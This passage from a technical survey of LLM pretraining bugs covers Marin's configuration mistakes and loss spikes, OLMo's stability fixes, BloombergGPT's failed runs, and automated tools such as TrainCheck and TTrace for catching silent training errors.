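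The team fixed the error without starting training over. They switched to the new settings and continued from the same weights, and the loss spiked briefly. Marin attributes the spike to the new angles but did not investigate it. At about the same time, the team also tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate by 70%, and either change could have contributed. The model had another 10 trillion tokens of training in which to adapt.

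The second mistake affected only the measurements. After the move, the team began keeping a running average of the weights and testing the averaged model, which usually does a little better than the latest weights. The correct rule is

new average = 0.995 × old average + 0.005 × current weight.

The engineer got the direction wrong, presumably by swapping the two factors. Suppose the old average of a weight is 1.00 and its current value is 1.10. The correct rule gives 1.0005, while the swapped one gives 1.0995. The "averaged" model was therefore almost a copy of the latest one, and the two scored about the same on early tests. Once the average worked, it had a steady advantage of about 0.015 bits per byte on one validation set. The lack of this advantage was a visible sign of the error, but the Marin team does not say whether it led to the discovery or how long the error lasted. Training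 never used the averaged weights, so the mistake did not harm the model itself.

A third mistake may have done more damage. At step 72,233 of the 32-billion-parameter run, the engineers added a filter against loss spikes. It tracked the average size of the last 128 optimizer updates and scaled down any new update whose size was more than two standard deviations above that average. They accidentally turned it off soon afterwards, and it stayed off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, a span of up to 200 billion tokens. Marin does not explain how anyone noticed.

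The run's worst instability came at the end of this gap, and Marin's engineers think the missing filter may have contributed. However, the model had been spiking long before step 74,000, and it spiked again after they restarted from step 80,000 with the filter on. That restart was not a clean test, because the weights at step 80,000 had already gone through 6,000 unfiltered steps. Restarting from step 74,000 with the filter on would have been a better test.

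Two short notes point to further mistakes in the 8-billion-parameter project. In Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, an engineer says the final run starts from a slightly earlier checkpoint because "I messed the red one up", referring to the colour of a curve. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v2 ("groovy-parrot")*, from an experimental cooldown a month earlier, has nearly the same sentence. Neither note describes the mistake. The engineer may have copied the sentence from one report to the other, so there may have been only one mistake.

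### Two instabilities that were not bugs

The most dramatic problem in the 32-billion-parameter run was its loss spikes. Percy Liang, who leads the project, posted the loss curve online about a month before the notes in Marin's June 2025 spike report. Some readers replied that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable because the loss recovered quickly each time. The engineers tightened gradient clipping, added the update filter and skipped suspicious steps, which made the spikes less severe but did not stop them.

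At about step 80,000, the loss had a small spike, which Marin calls the Bad Spike, and then settled at a higher level than before. The engineers tried skipping the step that had caused it. They also rebuilt the filter's record of recent updates so that it could recognise an abnormal update straight after a restart. This helped for a few thousand steps. Switching from AdamW to the Muon optimizer looked promising until that run deteriorated too.

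The Marin team finally added QK-Norm to the attention layers. An attention score is q·k/√d, where q and k are the query and key vectors and d is the number of entries in each. If q and k grow during training, the scores grow too, and a small change in the weights can then redirect nearly all of a token's attention. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard size before multiplying them. With 128 entries per vector, this limits the score to about 11, apart from any scaling factors that the model learns.

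The team added QK-Norm to the existing weights at step 80,000 and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The spikes disappeared, and although the loss was worse at first, it caught up within 10 billion tokens, or about 300 steps.

Under the definition used here, leaving out QK-Norm was a choice that turned out badly. The engineers knew about the method but decided they did not need it, because the 8-billion-parameter run and trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. They also point out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough.

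The bad shuffle may also have contributed to the spikes. Batches full of similar text push the weights in one direction more strongly than mixed batches do, which could set off spikes in a model that is already fragile. But if the linear shuffle was in use from step 0, it was still in use after step 80,000, when the spikes had gone, so it can't have been enough to cause them on its own.

The other instability appeared in an experimental cooldown of the 8-billion-parameter model. As the learning rate fell from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ towards 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, the training loss slowly began to rise. This puzzled Marin's engineers, who would have understood a sudden divergence. They reset the optimizer's averages and then removed weight decay, but neither helped. A second cooldown with a higher final learning rate had the same problem. They then logged the norms of the model's parts separately and found that the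 weights of the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token, were growing out of control.

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop the scores from drifting. Z-loss penalizes this drift, usually by adding c·(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Marin set c to 10⁻⁴. The penalty is then 0.04 at log Z = 20 but 1 at log Z = 100, which is large compared with a typical loss of 2 or 3. With this penalty, the loss stopped rising.

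Marin had left out z-loss on purpose to keep the first run simple, so this was not a bug either. The experience was useful when the training loss jumped late in the Bison cooldown. That model was already training with z-loss, so a repeat of the old problem was unlikely.

### The larger runs of 2026

Marin is now part of Open Athena, a non-profit, and trains mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The largest has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that this model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. The model uses both QK normalization and z-loss.

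Marin may have come close to leaving out z-loss again. According to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), the team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, and added z-loss after seeing an abnormal gradient norm in those tests. But Marin had already made z-loss its default after the 8-billion-parameter run. Either somebody had deliberately removed it to see whether the new design needed it, or the setting had been lost when the team wrote new code, which would be a bug. The tests used about 1% of the final run's compute.

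About two weeks into the main run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was going "almost boringly well" and that its loss matched the team's forecast. This is good evidence against a large error in the optimizer or the weights, but weaker evidence against mistakes like the old rotary settings. The 8-billion-parameter run used those settings for 2.7 trillion tokens with a healthy loss curve.

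The training loss also became harder to interpret later in the run. Dial's plot marks five changes: a new method for exchanging data between the chips that hold different experts, two changes to the data mixture and two increases in passage length. The engineers found the jump in Bison strange because they had changed nothing. A similar jump next to one of the changes marked in Dial would have looked normal.

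Older models are also becoming less useful as references. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that another of the new models, with 67 billion parameters, beats the 32-billion-parameter model on the benchmarks Marin used for that older model's release, with a tenth of the compute. A new model with such a large advantage could still beat an older one despite a bug that lowers its scores by several points, so a comparison like the one that exposed SmolLM3's seeding error could miss the bug.

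## OLMo, BloombergGPT and other accounts written after the run

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has released several generations of its OLMo language models, along with their data, code, logs and checkpoints. Its reports describe the training in detail but name few bugs. Most of the problems they discuss were settings that worked badly. Bloomberg's paper on BloombergGPT describes failed runs more openly and identifies one clear coding error, which the engineers found while investigating another problem.

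### The same model on two kinds of hardware

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI2 trained its first 7-billion-parameter model separately on two clusters to check that the code worked equally well on both. One was the LUMI supercomputer, where the team used up to 1,024 AMD MI250X GPUs, and the other had 216 Nvidia A100s. The batch sizes differed slightly, but the two models had nearly identical benchmark scores by 2 trillion tokens.

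This agreement makes a large hardware-specific error unlikely. If a routine for multiplying matrices had been inaccurate on AMD chips, only the model trained on them would have been worse. Both runs also used the training passages in the same order, which can help to explain a loss spike. A spike suggests a problem with the text if it occurs at the same token count on both clusters, or with the machines if it occurs on only one.

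But the two runs shared their code, data and most of their settings, so a mistake in any of these would have affected both. Identical seeds like SmolLM3's or a poor shuffle like Marin's could have weakened both models equally.

Noise in the benchmark scores could also have hidden a small fault on one cluster. The same weakness limited SmolLM3's comparison with SmolLM2.

AI2 later changed several settings that all of its first models had shared. One was ε, the small constant in the Adam optimizer. Every run used 10⁻⁵, so comparing the clusters could not have revealed that this value was too large.

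### Why the gradients kept growing

The investigation behind those changes began with OLMo-0424, an updated 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's gradient norm spiked often and rose slowly throughout the run. The larger gradient spikes often came before loss spikes. Bigger test models had more spikes, and the team concluded that a much larger run would diverge.

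To compare remedies, the researchers defined a spike score as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 values. In some tests, they also shortened the learning-rate warm-up so that the old design would quickly become unstable.

The OLMo team first looked at the text in the batches where spikes occurred. Many contained long repetitions, such as the same few characters over and over. The team removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row, and it made the training software ignore any that remained.

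Repetition did not always cause a spike. The same sequence could disturb a large model but not a small one, or cause a spike in one data order but not another, so an engineer who replayed a suspicious batch once and saw no spike could wrongly rule it out. Removing the repetitions had no effect on the slow rise in the gradient norm.

The initial weights were another suspected cause. OLMo-0424 used a published scheme that gave some matrices smaller initial weights in later layers. For a model with a width of 4,096, the standard deviation of the initial weights in a block's output matrix fell from 1/√(2 × 4,096), or 0.011, in the first layer to 0.002 in the 32nd. OLMo 2 uses a standard deviation of 0.02 throughout.

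The researchers could compare the two schemes before any training. They ran 50 documents through untrained models and calculated

λ = (1/n) · log(‖v′‖/‖v‖),

where n is the number of layers, v is the average activation vector at the first layer and v′ is the one at the last. They did the same for gradients. If λ is zero, the size stays the same from the first layer to the last. With 32 layers and λ = −0.05, the vector shrinks to a fifth of its size. The new scheme gave values closer to zero at every width tested.

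The new value, 0.02, was far too large in BigScience's tests with a 104-billion-parameter model. BigScience's later formula would give 0.009 for a model as wide as OLMo's. The best value evidently depends on the rest of the design, so an engineer can't recognise this kind of mistake from the value alone.

Weight decay explained much of the slow growth. At each step, the optimizer multiplied every weight by 1 − 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight that received no gradients would shrink to 5% of its size in 100,000 steps. Token embeddings became very small, and layer normalization rescaled them to a standard size. This made the gradients larger, because the same small change to a vector half as long has twice the effect after rescaling. AI2 stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings.

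Finally, the researchers reduced ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A rough calculation with Adam's update, m/(√v + ε), shows why 10⁻⁵ was too large. If a gradient of norm 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each entry is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as ε. For a steady gradient, the update is then only 55% of what it would be with a negligible ε. At a gradient norm of 0.2, it is 19%, so Adam no longer cancels out the overall size of the gradients.

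### Which of these findings were errors

| Finding | Result of the change | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences in the text | Far fewer gradient spikes | Missing filter; the code worked as intended |
| Initial weights | Spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03 | Choice later judged poor |
| Position of layer normalization, and no QK-Norm | Spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 | Choice later judged poor |
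| Weight decay on embeddings | Spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092 | Standard practice later judged poor |
| Adam's ε | Gradient norm settled faster and stayed lower | Possibly a wrong setting |

The tests used different baselines, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

The value of ε is the hardest to classify. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸, but Walsh and colleagues note that some popular training programs use 10⁻⁵. If somebody at AI2 copied the larger value without considering it, it was a wrong setting, like the default initial weights in BigScience's tests, but if the team chose it for stability, it was a poor choice. The first 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens with ε at 10⁻⁵, and OLMo-0424 trained on about 2.4 trillion with the same value, judging by its reported compute.

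Such settings are hard to judge early in a run. In another experiment, the researchers compared peak learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate gave a lower loss at first, and the lower rate overtook it only well after 200 billion tokens. A team that stopped the comparison at 100 billion tokens would have wrongly chosen the higher rate. When the researchers then reduced the learning rate to zero, the two models ended up almost equal.

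### Two versions of the same penalty

The closest thing to a software bug in the stability investigation involved z-loss, the penalty on drifting output scores that Marin also adopted. AI2 normally used a fast version from Flash Attention, a widely used library, and had written its own for setups where the library did not work.

Both versions calculated the same loss in the forward pass. But the curves separated when the team continued a run with its own version, because the two handled the backward pass differently. Walsh and colleagues suspect a difference in numerical precision but did not confirm it.

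One possible explanation is numerical precision. For a token that is not the correct answer, the ordinary loss gives a gradient of p, the token's probability. The penalty, c·(log Z)², adds 2c·log Z·p. With c = 10⁻⁴ and log Z = 10, the total is 1.002p. Neighbouring numbers in the BF16 format differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so rounding the total to BF16 would usually remove the extra 0.2%. Software that keeps the total in 32 bits would preserve it.

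The difference affected neither the ordinary training loss nor the benchmark scores. The team still discarded the run that used its own version and retrained from the point where it had switched. The report does not give the number of tokens lost or the time before someone noticed. To catch the difference before training, the developers would have had to compare the gradients as well as the two losses.

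### Faults in the machines and libraries

AI2 also had problems that slowed or stopped training without directly changing what the model learned. One came from garbage collection, in which a Python program pauses to free unused memory. Each process paused at its own time, and all the others had to wait for it. If each process pauses once in 1,000 steps, about 6% of steps are delayed with 64 processes and 64% with 1,024. Throughput was low and irregular, and often got worse as a run went on. The engineers turned off automatic collection and made all processes collect at the same step.

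Before the main runs, the team tested its two new clusters and found badly seated cables and a wrong setting that listed machines out of order in the software that connects GPUs. AI2's job scheduler also ran a small matrix multiplication on every GPU before each job and set aside any machine that failed. This test catches a broken GPU, but probably not one that makes a rare error after hours of work.

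Walsh and colleagues also mention that bugs in outside software libraries influenced the design of the earlier models. OLMo-0424 used layer normalization without adjustable weights, partly to avoid those bugs. By the time of OLMo 2, the bugs no longer mattered, and the team found no difference between the two forms in tests and went back to adjustable weights.

### What the reports leave out

The first OLMo report explains that design differently. Groeneveld and colleagues call normalization without adjustable weights the safest and fastest option, and their explanation doesn't mention library bugs. The two accounts are compatible, since avoiding faulty code is safer, but someone who read only the first report would mistake a workaround for an ordinary design decision.

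Polished reports can also contain mistakes about the settings themselves, which makes it harder to judge whether a run followed its plan.

| Detail | One statement | Another statement in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up, first 1-billion-parameter OLMo | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Weight of z-loss, OLMo 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Pretraining of OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion tokens | 7 trillion tokens |

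These may all be errors in the reports rather than in the training runs. For such details, the released configuration files and logs are better evidence than the reports. A researcher who copied the wrong z-loss weight from the report would train with a penalty ten times too strong or too weak.

Published accounts can also leave odd results unexplained. Walsh and colleagues averaged the weights of three models trained on the same mixture and report that the average always did at least as well as the best single model. But their table shows one averaged model scoring 43.0% on a set of 200 mathematics questions, while the best single model scores 60.5%, a difference of more than three standard errors. The low score could come from a typing error, a failure of averaging for that mixture or a fault in the evaluation. Marin's engineers found their leaked test questions by investigating an odd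 score like this one.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. The total, about 41,000 GPU-days, includes every restart after a crash and all other engineering delays, but the report's cost section doesn't list these separately. If repairs and restarts took even 5% of the total, they cost nearly $100,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

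The code history could fill some of these gaps, but it is split between two repositories. According to AI2's original training repository, *OLMo*, that version is no longer active and development has moved to OLMo-core. Someone looking for the fix to an old bug may have to search both.

### BloombergGPT and data in date order

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a 50-billion-parameter model for financial text. An appendix to *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes each attempt, including those that failed.

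In the first run, called v0, the engineers sorted the financial documents by month, starting in 2007, so that newer facts would replace older ones. They validated the model on text from 2022, so they expected its validation loss to be much higher than its training loss until the training data reached recent years.

After about a week, neither loss was improving much, and after step 20,000 there was almost no progress. The engineers could not tell whether the model had a problem or whether it would recover when it reached newer text. Waiting would have meant training for many more steps without a useful warning signal. They stopped the run, probably near step 26,000, after about ten days.

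The date order was deliberate, but it made bugs harder to detect because a large gap between the two losses, normally a warning sign, was expected. The next run, v1.0, used shuffled data and improved much faster. This does not prove that the date order caused v0's plateau, since v0 may also have had the problem that appeared in v1.0.

### A layer whose weights changed direction

After about 12,000 steps of v1.0, or 4.5 days, the gradient norm began to rise steadily. The validation loss sometimes jumped at the same time. The engineers tried four times to save the run.

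| Attempt | Starting point | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | Step 10,800 of v1.0 | Lower learning rate |
| v1.2 | Step 20,100 of v1.1 | Still lower learning rate, tighter gradient clipping |
| v1.3 | Step 10,800 of v1.0 | 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer |
| v1.4 | Step 12,000 of v1.3 | All of the above |

They also reshuffled the remaining data each time, and the gradient norm then started to rise again or showed early signs of doing so.

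The team then examined the weights, a method that had also revealed BLOOM's unequal copies. For each part of the model, the engineers plotted the norm of its weights divided by the square root of their number, to compare large and small parts. Every part followed a similar smooth curve except the layer normalization at the input of the first layer. Its multipliers, which scale each number that passes through, had been shrinking since the start but began to grow between steps 11,000 and 12,000. The 60 multipliers that the engineers plotted individually all followed this pattern.

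While investigating this, the engineers found a bug that applied weight decay to the multipliers. These start at 1, and programmers usually exempt them from weight decay, a custom the team traced to Google's BERT model. The team probably found the bug only after starting all four repair attempts, because none of them corrected it. By then, at least one attempt had passed step 20,100, so the bug had probably gone undetected for more than a week of training.

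Weight decay does not fully explain the strange curve, since it could account for the shrinking but not for the sudden growth. Its effect was also modest. If v1.0 used a weight decay of 0.1, as the next run did, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, decay alone would have reduced a multiplier from 1 to about 0.89 in 12,000 steps. The next matrices in the network could have grown slightly to compensate.

AI2's later work suggests another possible cause. Bloomberg's software applied weight decay to the embeddings too, which shrinks them, and small embeddings produce large gradients in the first layers. Bloomberg had also left out the extra normalization after the embeddings that had made BigScience's models more stable. This explanation would fit a problem in the first layers, but embeddings shrink gradually, so it is unclear why the multipliers would have changed direction so abruptly.

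The team started again with v2.0 and made eleven changes at once. These included correcting the weight decay, restoring the normalization after the embeddings, lowering the learning rate, lengthening the warm-up and changing the random seed. The team also began monitoring the normalization weights that had behaved strangely. Training then went smoothly for 42 days. *BloombergGPT* acknowledges that nobody can tell which change was responsible. Testing the changes separately could have required up to eleven more runs of at least 4.5 days each, the time v1.0 took to show the problem.

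### A plateau without a known cause

Forty-eight days into the v2.0 run, the engineers noticed that the validation loss had not improved for a week. It had been flat for 17,700 steps, from step 115,500 to step 133,200, before the team acted. The delay is understandable, because a day or two without progress so late in a run could easily be noise.

BloombergGPT's engineers worried that they were relying too much on one validation set, which contained only text from July 2022. They made a second set from training text that the model had not yet reached, and they also ran two general benchmarks, MMLU and part of BBH.

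| Step of v2.0 | Perplexity, July 2022 text | Perplexity, unseen training text | MMLU | BBH, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,300 | 8.43 | 8.60 | 37.77 | 43.57 |
| 115,500 | 8.30 | 8.43 | 38.79 | 43.10 |
| 126,600 | 8.34 | 8.40 | 37.86 | 42.37 |
| 133,200 | 8.35 | 8.38 | 37.02 | 42.26 |

The model was still improving slowly on text like its training data, but it was getting slightly worse on the newer text. Its MMLU score also fell by 1.8 points after step 115,500. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The plateau was probably real, but less complete than it looked on the original validation set.

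The team tried six variations, with lower learning rates, dropout and weaker weight decay. Some helped at first, but the validation loss flattened again in all of them. Reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 produced an identical curve, so excessive weight decay was at least not the immediate cause. With its budget nearly spent, the team stopped after using 77% of the training data. It never found out whether a bug, a poor setting or the limits of the model had caused the plateau.

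### What outside users can find

Bloomberg's engineers had to find their own mistakes because nobody else had the data and checkpoints. AI2 releases both, and outsiders can reconstruct the exact text of every batch in the first OLMo runs. Someone who sees a strange jump in a published loss curve can look up the text used for training at that step.

In *Issues*, allenai's public list of problems with the original OLMo code, one user reported in 2024 that training ended after a single pass through the data. AI2 had continued some of its own models into a second pass, so either the public version had a fault or the user had missed a setting. Another user could not open a file because the archive was damaged. Neither report is evidence of a fault in the released models.

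Researchers can sometimes find signs of a less obvious error, test questions in the training data, by training a released model further. Ettinger and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each correct answer. Suppose this raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 40% to 60%, and random rewards raise it just as much. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had what it needed to reach 60%. One explanation is that it had already been trained on the test questions.

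This method works even if the developer has not released the data, but it can't prove a leak. The model may instead have learned to write its answers in the expected format, and Ettinger and colleagues note that correcting a prompt can improve a score more than reinforcement learning does. With OLMo, a researcher can find out whether there was a leak by searching the training text for the test questions. For its own reinforcement-learning experiments, AI2 removed material that overlapped with the earlier training data.

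Outside reports usually arrive after training has ended, too late to save the compute. Developers can catch some mistakes earlier with regression tests, which train briefly after each code change and compare the result with a stored one. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / allenai/OLMo issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's public discussions, lists a proposal to add such tests to the OLMo code. The proposal has a higher number than the user reports from spring 2024, so it came after them, and AI2 had already released its first models by then. Regression tests only detect changes in the result, so they won't catch a bug that was already in the code when the result was stored.

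## Automated checks tested against known training bugs

The engineers behind BLOOM and BloombergGPT found their bugs while investigating something else. Since 2025, several groups have built tools that look for such errors automatically, and some have tested them on bugs from real projects. The tools work well on errors in the training code but help much less with mistakes in the data.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

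TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues tested on BLOOM's bug, checks rules that should hold at every training step. It derives these rules from short runs of programs that probably work correctly, such as a library's official examples. Handwritten rules would soon be out of date because training software changes so often.

While an example program trains, TrainCheck records calls to the library's functions and changes to the model and the optimizer. It stores a short fingerprint of each weight matrix, which is enough to tell whether two matrices are equal. It then looks in the record for five kinds of rule: two values must be equal, one function must run inside another, several functions must run in a fixed order, a function's inputs must meet some condition, or a function's outputs must meet some condition.

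Most rules hold only under certain conditions, and TrainCheck has to identify them. For BLOOM's bug, it starts with the hypothesis that any two weights are equal. In the example run, 38 pairs failed this test for every pair that passed. TrainCheck then looks for properties that distinguish the equal pairs from the rest. The table shows a simplified case with four pairs.

| Pair of weights | Equal | Same name | Not split | Different ranks | On a GPU |
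|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization in layer 1, ranks 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention matrix in layer 1, ranks 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization in layer 1 on rank 0 and in layer 2 on rank 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization in layers 1 and 2, both on rank 0 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

TrainCheck drops "on a GPU" because every unequal pair has that property too. Each of the other three properties is missing from at least one unequal pair, so TrainCheck keeps them as the rule's conditions. The full rule is that two weights must have equal values at every step if they have the same name, are not split and are on different tensor-parallel ranks. If TrainCheck can't find conditions that separate the equal pairs from the unequal ones, it discards the guess.

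The example run for this rule used only two GPUs, a model with 70 million parameters, and the older FP16 optimizer. The rule still caught the error in the BF16 optimizer because it concerns the weights, not the code that updates them. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, clipping first took effect at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. Only the normalization weights on tensor-parallel ranks broke the rule, which pointed to the cause. BLOOM's steps took just under two minutes each, so its team could have learned of the bug within minutes of the first clipped update instead of after ten days.

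### How many errors the rules caught

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 known silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 within one step. Its reports identified the exact cause of ten and came close for the other eight. For comparison, they ran three kinds of detector that look for spikes, stalls and other anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm. Together these detectors caught two errors, both in models that had stopped learning.

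TrainCheck missed one error in which the software miscounted steps and ended training early, and another that damaged saved checkpoints without affecting training. It does not track ordinary counters or a function's temporary variables.

The 90% detection rate is probably higher than a team could expect with unknown bugs. The researchers chose errors with known causes that they could reproduce, and designed the five kinds of rule after studying 88 similar errors. The rate also depends on which example programs TrainCheck learns from. With five randomly chosen official examples, it caught an average of 76% of the 18 errors, or about 14. One error involved mixture-of-experts layers, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed examples trains a model with them.

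To measure false alarms, the researchers applied TrainCheck's rules to programs without known bugs, from a collection of 63. The false-alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. Engineers may still have to sort through many reports. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. More than half of those 48 concerned missing calls to ReLU, a function the model did not use.

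Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so the researchers kept only the 100 most important. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long to train. For SmolLM3's final run, 2% would have been about 4,400 GPU-hours, compared with the nearly 20,000 the team lost to the seeding error. But the researchers measured the slowdown on machines with at most eight GPUs, and the slowdown could differ on hundreds.

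TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs, three of which developers have since fixed. In one bug, the optimizer held the original weights while the model used new ones, so training did not update the model.

The method relies on correct example programs. If TrainCheck had been given SmolLM3's faulty software as an example, it might have inferred a rule that seeds must be equal and raised an alarm when the team fixed the bug.

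### Comparing a distributed run with a trusted version

*TTrace* describes a tool that needs no learned rules. It runs one training step on several chips and the same step on a single chip, where programmers are less likely to make mistakes. Both runs start with the same weights and text. The tool then reassembles the outputs and gradients split across the chips and compares them with the single-chip results, layer by layer.

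The single-device and distributed results never match exactly because of rounding. To find out how much difference is normal, the tool repeats the single-device step with the input changed by about one rounding error. If this changes a layer's output by 1%, a 1.5% difference between the two versions is probably due to rounding, but a 40% difference is not. In the published tests, bugs caused differences about 100 times the rounding error of the number format.

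The tool detected all 11 known bugs that its developers reproduced in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, and it also found three new ones. One of the new bugs left out an exchange of normalization gradients under sequence parallelism, so the ranks' copies of the normalization weights could drift apart. One of the known bugs made ranks look up the wrong vectors for some words. It took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to affect the loss by 3%, while the tool found it in 54 seconds.

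However, the tool sets the starting weights itself, so it would probably miss a seeding error like SmolLM3's. It also tests only one step with one set of inputs.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. The tool translates the single-device model and the plan for distributing it into formulas, then checks that the two are equivalent. Suppose two ranks compute parts R₁ and R₂ of a gradient, and an all-reduce should leave each rank with the sum R₁ + R₂. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, the first rank holds only R₁, and the proof fails because R₁ does not equal R₁ + R₂ for every input.

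To keep the proof manageable, the tool divides the network into stages and replaces large matrices with small ones of the same structure, in a way that guarantees the result for the full size. It verified plans for Llama 3 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, taking up to half a day for the largest models. The plans were made with nnScaler, the training software that the tool is built into, so the proofs do not cover the code that Meta and DeepSeek used. The proofs also use exact arithmetic, so they can't reveal overflows like those in OPT-175B, and they assume that the single-device model is correct.

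*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last assumption by using references external to the software under test. The system, used at Amazon, takes software for further training of published models and compares it with the official releases. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems in three training programs and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, and comparisons with a reference first revealed 29 of those 32. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed Amazon's test of whether training follows the recipe and stays stable.

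One of the silent problems swapped the rows and columns of some matrices while loading a model. The matrices were square, so the software raised no error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, as it would in a healthy run.

To check gradients, the system calculates

s = ‖g − g_ref‖/‖g_ref‖

for each part of the model, where g is the gradient from the software under test and g_ref is the reference gradient. It reports an error if s is more than four times the normal noise. In the cases that Wen and colleagues examined, s reached 3.44 times the noise without a known defect and was at least 4.35 times the noise with one. The margin is narrow, so the check could miss a slightly smaller defect.

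*OpGuard* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that compares, bit by bit, two runs that should be identical and finds the first operation at which they differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty problems in real training runs.

### An exact test after each software update

Argonne National Laboratory uses a simple form of exact comparison to test software updates. It trains its AuroraGPT models on a supercomputer with Intel chips, using its own version of torchtitan, a training library from the makers of PyTorch. The original library changes quickly, and Argonne merged those changes 46 times in seven weeks (Foreman, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, 2026).

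After each merge, the team trains a model for 50 steps with everything fixed, including the random seeds, the text and the order of additions. The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must match the stored values exactly. If they don't, the team tests the version halfway through the list of changes, then repeats this on whichever half contains the error. Finding one faulty change among 64 takes six tests.

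*Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that this test caught immediately after an update in April 2026. With tensor parallelism, the software reported a loss of 1.07 at the first step. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 256,128 possible tokens has a loss of ln 256,128, or 12.45, so the reported value was impossible. The software had left out a sum across ranks and reported one twelfth of the true loss. The gradients were correct and the model learned normally, but the team's main loss curve was wrong.

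Like the regression tests proposed for OLMo, this test can't detect an error that is already in the stored baseline. Another of Argonne's bugs shows how such an error could pass. The software kept the main copy of the weights in BF16, whereas BLOOM's optimizer kept one in FP32. The normalization weights start at 1, and the next larger number in BF16 is about 1.008. The optimizer's updates were only about 0.000016, so rounding left the weights unchanged. At step 17,400, all 25 sets of normalization weights were still exactly 1. At the project's usual batch size of 50 million tokens, that is about 875 billion tokens of training with the bug.

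The loss curve looked reasonable. Foreman and colleagues noticed the problem because the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at about 27%, roughly what random guessing would give. A 50-step test would have shown no difference because both runs it compared would have had frozen weights.

Foreman and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the frozen normalization weights, but these probably don't fully explain them. AI2's first OLMo models had no adjustable normalization weights and still learned well. The same rounding also affects the large matrices. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, a typical size for a starting weight, so an update of 0.000016 is rounded away there too. In one setup that Wen and colleagues tested, which also updated BF16 weights directly, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed at a step kept their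 old values.

A short test also misses errors that appear late or only at full scale. Fifty steps are 0.03% of Argonne's longest run. The jump that exposed Marin's poor shuffle came near step 190,000, and some of BLOOM's freezes occurred only when the run used all 48 machines.

A harmless change, such as reordering additions to speed up training, can make the results differ from the stored ones. The team then has to store new results, and any bug in the same update becomes part of the baseline.

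### A loss forecast as an alarm

A loss forecast can cover the whole run. Marin's 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss than the forecast 2.252, according to the summary published with Liang's post. The forecast was public before training began, so the team could not adjust it to fit the result.

Teams usually make such forecasts by training smaller models and extending the trend. In this invented example, the part of the loss above 1.5 shrinks by about a fifth each time computation grows tenfold.

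| Operations | Loss | Loss above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.97 | 1.47 |
| 10²¹ | 2.68 | 1.18 |
| 10²² | 2.44 | 0.94 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 2.252 | 0.752 |

The floor of 1.5 is an estimate. A floor of 1.7 fits the three small runs nearly as well and gives a forecast of 2.265, so a forecast error of 0.01 or 0.02 is hard to avoid. Healthy runs also differ slightly from one another. When Argonne moved to torchtitan, the loss differed by about 0.02 from the old software's loss after the same number of tokens. Foreman and colleagues treated this as ordinary variation between runs, and it may well have been, but a bug could have produced the same difference.

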